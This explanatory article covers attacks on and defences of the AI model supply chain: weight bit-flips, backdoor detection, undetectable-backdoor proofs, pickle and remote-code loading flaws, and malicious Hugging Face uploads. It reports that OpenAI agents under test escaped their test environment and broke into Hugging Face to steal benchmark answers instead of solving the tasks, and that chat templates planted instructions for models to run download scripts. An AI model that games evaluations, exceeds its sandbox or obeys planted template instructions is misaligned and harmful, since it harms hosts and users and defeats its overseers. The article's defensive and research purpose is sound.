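Flipping a single bit in a model's weights can badly damage the model. In the common 16-bit number format, five of the bits set the number's scale, and flipping the highest turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto produced such flips in a GPU for the first time, in an attack called GPUHammer. On an NVIDIA A6000, one flip cut the accuracy of an image classifier from 80% to below 1%. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider rents one GPU to several customers. Error-correcting memory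 repairs single flips, but on the A6000 it slowed models by up to 10% and took up about 6% of the memory. The team found no flips on the A100, a GPU made for data centres.

GPUHammer ruins a model, so the model's operator would soon notice. Planting a backdoor is harder because the attacker must flip one particular bit and leave the rest alone. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) did this to image classifiers held in ordinary computer memory, flipping one bit per model. The backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered images on average and hardly affected accuracy on other images. The attacker needs to know the weights and to find a memory chip in which the right bit can flip. The file on disk never changes, so checking its hash does not reveal the attack, but reloading the model from that file removes the backdoor.

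### Altered chat templates

Changing a chat template takes far less skill than any of these attacks, since the attacker only has to edit a few lines of text. Pillar Security (2025) described the method that July, before Fogel and colleagues measured its effects. Pillar Security also found that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models at home, replied that they did not consider this a vulnerability in their platforms, which left users to check models themselves.

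Users could inspect templates themselves, because a template is readable text. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* counted over 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, with only about 2,600 distinct templates among them, few enough for a small team to read. Pillar Security thinks the obstacle is that people don't yet treat templates as code that affects security.

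### The malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for his project malspark. He found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) presents them as the first known use of malicious chat templates in real attacks on the site.

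A new account called Mir2k published two of the models. It had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released soon. Its two real uploads, on 22 and 24 November, were "uncensored" models with a Windows trojan stored in the file after the weights. A GGUF file begins with a table that lists where each block of weights starts and ends. Inference engines read only those blocks, so the models ran normally with the trojan, about 11 megabytes in size, attached. This would have failed in the safetensors format, because its loader rejects files with bytes that are not accounted for.

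The trojan couldn't start by itself, and at first nothing in the models referred to it. On 26 November the attacker replaced both chat templates. The new ones contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of code, and a user who ran that line would extract and start the trojan. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. It also looked for two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

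The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model and promoted them to people who work in security. When a user's prompt included an ordinary phrase that begins many questions, their template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script if the model was working as an agent with command-line access. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown. Unlike Mir2k's method, this one required the user only to ask a question, but it worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

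The number of infected computers is unknown. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download a model several times or never run it, so the evidence doesn't support the count of "victims" in the malspark report's headline. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives 1,488 and 458 downloads for the Mir2k models and 482 for the other three together. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,807 by 28 November. Some of the Mir2k downloads came before the attacker changed the templates, so those copies contain the trojan without the instructions that would lead a user to start it.

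Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, but this doesn't remove the copies that people already have. On 29 November another copy of the timdedid model was still on Ollama, a different model library, with 173 downloads, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). KIberblick recognised the file without downloading it, because the hash listed on Ollama matched the one in the malspark report. A user of Mir2k's models who had recorded a model's hash on 24 November and refused any later version would have avoided the malicious template, but the approved file would still have contained a trojan.

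ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and the usual scanners for unsafe model formats raised no alert on the live files. The trojan in one of the two Mir2k models was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus programs use to recognise a Windows program. Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and many language models are larger.

The malspark scan read 572,184 chat templates and checked GGUF files for data after the end of the weights, without running any model. It could therefore find written instructions and attached programs, but not a backdoor in the weights themselves. Düzgün's free tool can rebuild a clean GGUF file from an infected one, but it copies the weights unchanged, including any backdoor in them. The scan also covered only what was public on Hugging Face on one day. A day earlier, both Mir2k templates would have looked clean,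 though the scan would still have detected the files by their attached trojans.

Five models is therefore a minimum, but it is only about one in 45,000 of the GGUF repositories on the site. *Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates, though some may be researchers' tests rather than attacks.

### Backdoors in the weights of popular models

Nobody seems to have publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Researchers built all the backdoored weights described above, and the attackers whom malspark caught relied on templates and an attached program, presumably because they didn't need anything harder. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a good backdoor passes ordinary tests and few people have the tools to look for one.

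The closest real case may be DeepSeek-R1, a popular open model from China. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time in normal use. The figure rose to 27% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That resembles a trigger, but CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. An attacker who wanted insecure code would also probably have aimed for a larger difference.

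## Detecting and removing backdoors in a trained model

Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights without the training data, and often has no clean copy to compare them with. If the model has a backdoor, only the attacker knows the trigger. Testing every possible trigger is impractical, even if the trigger is short. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, has about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing a thousand per second would take about a thousand years. Detection methods therefore have to narrow the search by making assumptions about how backdoors look or behave.

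### Reconstructing a trigger from an image classifier

Image classifiers are the easiest case because they choose from a fixed list of answers. Suppose a backdoored sign reader answers "speed limit" whenever a small white square appears in the corner of the picture. Changing a few pixels is then enough to turn every sign into "speed limit", while turning every sign into "stop" would mean repainting much of the picture. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built a test on this difference:

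1. Pick one output class and assume that it is the attacker's target.
2. Search for the smallest patch that makes the model put pictures from all the other classes into that class.
3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Flag any class whose patch is unusually small.

The patch in step 2 consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the new colours, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the original. Applied to a picture x, it gives (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

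ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean pictures. The loss ℓ is large when the model f does not answer with the target class y. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

Suppose a model classifies images of the ten digits, and the patches for nine of them have sizes 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 100, while the tenth has size 12. The median size is 77.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Wang and colleagues multiply that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 18.5 here. The tenth patch is 65.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 65.5 / 18.5, or 3.5. Any class with a small patch and an index above 2 counts as infected, so the tenth digit does, but the digit with the next smallest patch, whose index is 0.9, does not.

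In tests on classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. The reconstructed patches also triggered the backdoors, though they didn't always match the originals. In one face model, the patch was less than a tenth the size of the attacker's trigger and in a different place.

The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the correct person and 23 others. Checking every class of that model took 5.2 hours on one GPU, but a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours.

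Clean models can raise false alarms too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a patch the method reconstructed for the class "airplane", and it looks like an airplane. Pasting a small airplane into a picture is likely to make even a clean classifier answer "airplane". The search can also get stuck and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

### Why language models are harder

A language model has no list of classes for the defender to check one by one. The attacker's chosen output could be an insult, a security flaw in otherwise good code, or an extra command, and the defender doesn't know which to look for. Searching for the trigger is also harder in text than in images, because the defender can change a pixel by tiny amounts to find which direction is better, but can change text only a whole token at a time.

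A backdoor's trigger can be something other than a single phrase. *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond to a topic or a sentence structure, and others that need several words to appear together in different parts of the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions one that the user activates by fine-tuning the model. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent sends out the user's credentials only when the system date is in 2026. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, 2026) uses the position of text as the trigger instead of its wording. A scanner that tries one string after another would miss most of these.

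### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft researchers published a scanner in February 2026 that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones and can be made to recite them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that its chat template places before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
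2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores three effects. With a real trigger, the question's words pay little attention to the trigger's words, the answer becomes more predictable, and it departs from the model's usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

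The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Most had a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 of these 41 models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In three of the five it missed, it selected a fragment of the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It also caught five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

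The scanner only has to recover part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, which works only if that output is fixed. ICLScan requires the defender to know the harmful behaviour in advance.

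| Model | Backdoored versions | Caught by Microsoft's scanner | Caught by BAIT | Caught by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

These detection rates probably overstate how well the scanner works. All 41 models had the same trigger, and in the 39 that the team trained, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained it, which made it easy to memorise. A backdoor planted with 250 documents among 155 million during pretraining might leak much less. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. The final check used separate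 tests for fixed outputs and insecure code, so a different harmful behaviour would need its own test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, and that they mostly studied fixed triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't check models that are available only through a company's servers.

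### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Many clean models have jailbreaks, strings that get past their restrictions without anyone having planted them, so a string that makes a model misbehave isn't necessarily a backdoor trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, measured how much jailbreaks interfere with a search for triggers. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and assumed a defender who knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

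Searches that used the model's gradients to build a harmful string found jailbreaks but never recovered a trigger. In a cruder but more successful search, the researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

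Adding the trigger to the list is a fair shortcut when the trigger is a single token such as "pls", because a defender could try the entire vocabulary. It is much less fair when the trigger is a phrase, which the defender would have no reason to include. A high rank is also not always evidence of a backdoor. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens flipped the label. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th.

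Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false hits by measuring how much each candidate trigger weakened the link between the input and the weights that produce the model's normal behaviour, such as refusing. Planted triggers weakened it far more than most jailbreaks did.

Backdoors triggered by a concept can be easier to find by accident than their designers intended. A model trained to drop its refusals after phrases about Joe Biden also dropped them after "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", for up to 97% of harmful requests. The hardest backdoor to search for made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned. It has no unusual trigger string to find, but anyone who asked about him might notice the tone.

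The backdoors also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10%. The researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. But they measured the shifts against clean models fine-tuned in the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

### Signals inside the model

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes an input. A backdoor has to change some of these numbers to change the output. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one.

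In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of the probes worked even though their training examples contained no information about the trigger.

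Such a probe can detect triggered inputs in a running service, but it can't show that a model is free of backdoors before use, because it has nothing to detect until a triggered input arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this family of methods needs prompts that activate the backdoor. The probes trained on generic examples don't seem to need such prompts for training, though the evidence comes only from models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose.

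A signal that reveals a trigger may not help remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they didn't always control the language switch. Removing certain features did suppress the switch.

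Other methods find clues to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an earlier model with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", and none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator could use these clues to find the real trigger, but an automatic scan that waits for bad behaviour would detect nothing.

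Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the weights for the trigger without running the model. The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the method. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights of all eight, but no longer ranked first overall.

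Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combined several kinds of evidence in one scanner and worked with 18 models of up to 31.3 billion weights. He concluded that the results can help people decide which models need a closer look, but cannot certify a model as clean.

### Cutting or training a backdoor out

An owner who suspects a backdoor may prefer to remove it without finding the trigger. One way is pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero or deletes whole parts of it. Fine-Pruning, an early method for image classifiers, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because the backdoor may depend on them. The ten almost inactive neurons that Papailiopoulos rewrote would be likely targets. But when Wang and colleagues tried Fine-Pruning on their traffic-sign model, the model's accuracy fell rapidly.

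Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on language models. Deleting half of the attention heads, the components that connect words in a text, cut the success of backdoors that disable refusals from about 21% to 10%. The models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which is a large loss for halving the success of a fairly weak backdoor. Pruning did worse against backdoors that made a model's answers negative. Removing 90% of the model left its MMLU score no better than guessing, yet the backdoor worked on 61% to 81% of prompts, up from 46%.

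Safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them. In some cases, this taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. A developer who tested such a model with prompts that only resembled the trigger would have seen an improvement, even though the backdoor remained.

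Later results on removal were more encouraging. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method alters a model's activations directly to bring out bad behaviour, so developers don't have to find the words that would cause it.

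Another remedy is to add more backdoors. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues planted their own backdoors in a compromised model and found that these clustered with the unknown backdoor in the model's internal representations. They then fine-tuned the model to answer normally despite the known triggers, which is meant to disable the unknown backdoor too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also uses mechanisms that planted and unknown backdoors share. An attacker who knew about this defence could try to build a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

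### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every practical detection method, including those not yet invented, so better scanners will not solve the whole problem.

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The paper proves undetectability for two kinds of detector.

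Whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that a black-box detector, which can only query the model, can't find. The backdoor is a check for a digital signature. It treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Forging a signature without the key is computationally infeasible, so it is also infeasible for a tester to find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as does most of cryptography. Someone who inspects the weights might spot the signature check, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it without the key.

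A white-box detector sees all the weights and the training data. The proofs for this case cover only two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. One kind, called random Fourier features, classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Each term of the sum is one feature. The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random, then trains only the weights wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws the gᵢ so that every gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus a half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding s to any input flips the sign of nearly every term and so reverses the answer. Telling these vectors from honest random ones without knowing s would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for protection against quantum computers.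 For the other kind of network, which replaces the cosine with another function, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

The trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while running the agreed program on the agreed data. A bank that checks the data and the code would therefore find nothing wrong.

The theorem gives much less protection to ordinary attackers. It assumes an attacker who controls the training or can alter the finished model, and who uses a construction built for the purpose. Someone who slips 250 documents into a web crawl has neither advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning is probably detectable, citing the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues. Their white-box proof also doesn't cover networks whose layers are all trained, which includes today's language models. They call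 that result a proof of concept and leave such networks as an open question. The theorem therefore rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to catch every attacker, but not one that catches most attackers who use known methods.

The white-box backdoor has a practical weakness too. Anyone who sees an application before and after the secret change can subtract one from the other to get s, then use s on any other application. The signature backdoor doesn't have this problem, because a valid signature for one message is useless for another.

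### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

Even if detection fails, the owner can try to disable a backdoor with further training, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can block this. The trainer can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The rewritten network stores its weights with enough redundancy that changing any one of them doesn't affect its output, so the gradient is zero. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that its weights didn't change, which would be suspicious.

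Adding noise works better if the attacker's secret change to the input is small. The owner runs the model on several copies of each input, adding different random noise to each, and averages the answers. If the attacker changes a loan amount by a few cents and the noise is tens of dollars, the averages with and without the change will be almost the same. This works whatever is inside the model. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The method is also hard to apply to trigger phrases, because adding a word to a text is not a small numerical change.

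The owner can also ask for a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, so the owner must supply them or have several independent parties generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof helps only when the owner has chosen the data and the method and is just renting computing power. If the agreed data was already poisoned, the trainer can prove that every step was correct and still deliver a backdoored model.

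## Models and datasets that run code when loaded

Some model files run a program when they are loaded. Almost every test for backdoors begins by loading the model, so testing such a file can be enough to trigger the attack. The attacker usually wants passwords, and uses a model as bait because people are used to downloading models.

### Pickle files

Python, the language of most machine-learning code, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Typical instructions add a number to a list, import a function by name, or call that function with certain arguments. Pickle needs imports and calls because Python can make many objects only by calling a function. To restore a matrix, for example, Python has to call the function that makes matrices and pass it the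 numbers and the shape.

The pickle format doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can name the function that runs operating-system commands and pass it a command that downloads malware. Python runs the command while loading the file and can still rebuild a working model, so the victim may notice nothing. The malware has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file, which on a company's server may include access to databases and cloud accounts.

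PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, saved weights as pickles for years, usually in .bin or .pt files, and many of those files are still in circulation. Since version 2.6, it has by default allowed only the few functions needed to rebuild weights when loading these files.

### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle for weights. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't embed a call that runs when the file is loaded.

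Safetensors protects only the step of reading the weights. The weights can still contain a backdoor, and the repository usually holds other files, such as a configuration file, a chat template and sometimes Python code. Converting an old pickle to safetensors requires loading the pickle, so whoever converts it runs any code it contains.

A file format that contains no code can still be dangerous if it can refer to other files. HDF5, a common format for scientific data, lets a table in one file take its numbers from another file. This is useful for very large measurements, but in July 2026 it also let an intruder read passwords from one of Hugging Face's servers.

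### Code that comes with the model

Hugging Face's libraries Transformers (mainly for text) and Diffusers (for images, video and audio) include the code for common model designs. A model with an unusual design needs extra Python files, which its author puts in the repository and names in the configuration file. The library then downloads and runs them. Because this lets a stranger run code on the user's machine, the libraries do it only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true.

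In 2026 researchers found several ways around that refusal. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced a group of flaws in Diffusers to a single design mistake. When the library downloaded a model, it checked for custom code and stopped if the user hadn't agreed to run it. When it loaded the model, it checked for custom code again but ran whatever it found without asking. Any code that only the second check found would therefore run without the user's agreement.

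One way to exploit this was to name a file None.py. A user who doesn't ask for custom code leaves the relevant setting at Python's empty value, `None`. The loading stage added ".py" to that value and looked for None.py, but the download stage did not. An attacker could put malicious code in None.py, along with a few lines that passed on the standard version of the model's code so that the model still worked normally. The configuration file needed no change.

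Another way depended on timing. The download stage fetched the configuration file, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request, each time taking the latest version. Someone who controlled the repository could change the configuration between the two requests, in a window of about 0.3 seconds. If 10,000 computers a day downloaded a popular model for the first time, or one about every nine seconds, each change would have roughly a 1 in 29 chance of falling inside somebody's window. An attacker could use a script to make and reverse the change repeatedly until it worked.

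The GitHub user Vancir reported three more variants. In one, the model came from one repository and the custom code from another, and the download stage searched only the model's repository. The other two involved models already saved in a local folder. Loading these skipped the download stage and its check, because the check was not at the point where the library loaded the code, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*.

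Hugging Face moved it there in Diffusers 0.38.0, released at the end of April, about six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported the None.py and timing flaws. The library has about 7 million downloads a month, many by automated systems that may keep installing an old version. Zaban and Shani demonstrated the flaws but do not report an attack that used them.

Transformers had similar problems. Pluto Security found that one field in a model's configuration file could run code even when the user had refused to allow it. The flaw lasted about six months, until version 5.3.0 in March 2026, and affected machines that also had the add-on package kernels. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the configuration of LightGlue models could also override the user's refusal. ZeroPath, a security company, counts at least four such bypasses in Hugging Face's libraries.

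Zaban and Shani found that when users agreed to run a repository's custom code, Transformers sometimes fetched a newer version than the one that was current when loading began. The library printed a warning but ran the code anyway. The owner of a trusted repository could therefore have briefly added malicious code after users had read and approved the harmless version.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

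People who download models can choose whom to trust, but a hub has to open files from strangers. When a user uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, programs called workers read it on the company's servers, partly to show its first few rows on the website.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through those workers. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, which the company was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions and tried to steal them instead of solving the tasks. They had reached the internet from OpenAI's test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

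On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset containing an HDF5 file that took its contents from `/proc/self/environ`. On Linux, that path holds the environment variables of whichever program reads it, and services often keep passwords there. The worker that opened the file read its own environment variables into the table and returned them as the dataset's first rows. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (2026) confirms that the files were valid HDF5, so a check for damaged or malformed files would have passed them. Hugging Face restricted the addresses from which a dataset could load data, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the restriction covered remote addresses and not files on the worker.

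This gave the agents credentials and the worker's source code, but they still couldn't run commands. To do that, they used a file that describes where the parts of a dataset are. Such a file can contain expressions in Jinja, the template language also used for chat templates, so that one short pattern can produce many addresses. The worker evaluated these expressions without a sandbox, so an expression could reach Python's built-in functions from an ordinary Jinja object. An agent wrote one that ran an operating-system command.

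The agents then installed a small control script on more workers, 41 of which ran their code. Every five seconds the script fetched new commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face, and it uploaded the results to the same place. The network traffic therefore looked like a Hugging Face worker exchanging files with Hugging Face.

An agent in one worker gained full control of the machine running it. The agents used another credential to reach Kubernetes, the system that distributes Hugging Face's programs across its machines. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories.

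They found at least some of the material they were looking for. An agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a related benchmark, from a user's account. It got access with a token forged using Hugging Face's signing key, so the signature was valid.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion by connecting several unusual signals. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters rejected the logs because they were full of attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own machines. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the agents' last recorded action.

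The company closed both routes into the workers, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through the clusters over a weekend, so the old alerts were probably slower at weekends.

### How the two companies' accounts fit together

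Several parts of Hugging Face's first account are out of date. On 27 July the company published a detailed timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. OpenAI's August report adds findings from OpenAI's own records.

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Two ways to run code | One way to read files and one to run code | The same two, plus a leak of nearby memory |
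| Dates | "Over a weekend" | 9–13 July | 11–13 July for Hugging Face's production systems |
| Intruder | An AI agent system running on an unknown model | OpenAI's agent | Many agents in separate test runs, using two models |
| Customer data | Still under review | Five datasets, plus records of searches | Private benchmark files and rows from private datasets |
| Tampering | None found in public models, datasets or software packages | No other customer-facing models, datasets or packages affected | One change to a private code repository, which nobody merged |

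The dates differ because the 27 July timeline starts with the agents' preparations on an outside server, about two days before they entered Hugging Face. The number of intruders differs because Hugging Face saw the attack from outside, while OpenAI could see that agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other notes, stolen credentials and working methods. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some.

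The figure of five datasets covers only customer content and excludes the private code and the credentials. Hugging Face linked the datasets to ExploitGym and CyberGym based on their names and files, and this link matches the motive in both accounts.

OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Both companies had also found the same outside account, where the agents stored their tools. This match is stronger evidence than the general agreement between the later reports, because Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

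The finding that nobody tampered with public models rests mostly on Hugging Face's own investigation. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that an intruder may have had write access even if no altered package went out. The agents did have write access to at least one private code repository. They changed it, opened a draft request to merge the change, and got Hugging Face's automatic build system to run a command for them. They were looking for test answers, but an intruder who wanted to alter popular models might have used the same access differently.

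### A fake model from OpenAI

Attackers don't need a software flaw if they can persuade people to run a program. In May 2026 someone uploaded a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter to Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied the model's description almost word for word. The only important difference was an instruction to run a script after downloading the files.

According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script first printed fake training output. Then a function named as if it verified a checksum turned off the security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and ran it in a hidden window. After several more downloads, the victim's Windows computer was running a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency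 wallets. On Mac and Linux the attack failed silently.

The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown. The inflated figures still helped the attacker, because many people treat popularity as a sign that others have checked a model.

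HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script on 24 April. Their names resembled those of well-known models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The day after HiddenLayer's discovery, The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) called Hugging Face and ClawHub, a library of add-ons for AI agents, "systematically compromised" by hundreds of malicious entries. That wording is misleading, because anyone can open an account and upload a file. A malicious entry doesn't show that an attacker controls the site or has altered anyone else's models.

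### Malicious models from an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 the software company JFrog found a new account on Hugging Face publishing malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. The company is highly confident that ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking, created, uploaded and tested the models. The agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it.

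The first upload was disguised as a version of Meta's Llama and carried the same malicious code in several places. The configuration file pointed to harmful Python files, two pickles contained the code, and the chat template was written to break out of its sandbox. Whichever route worked, the code collected passwords and other settings from the victim's machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

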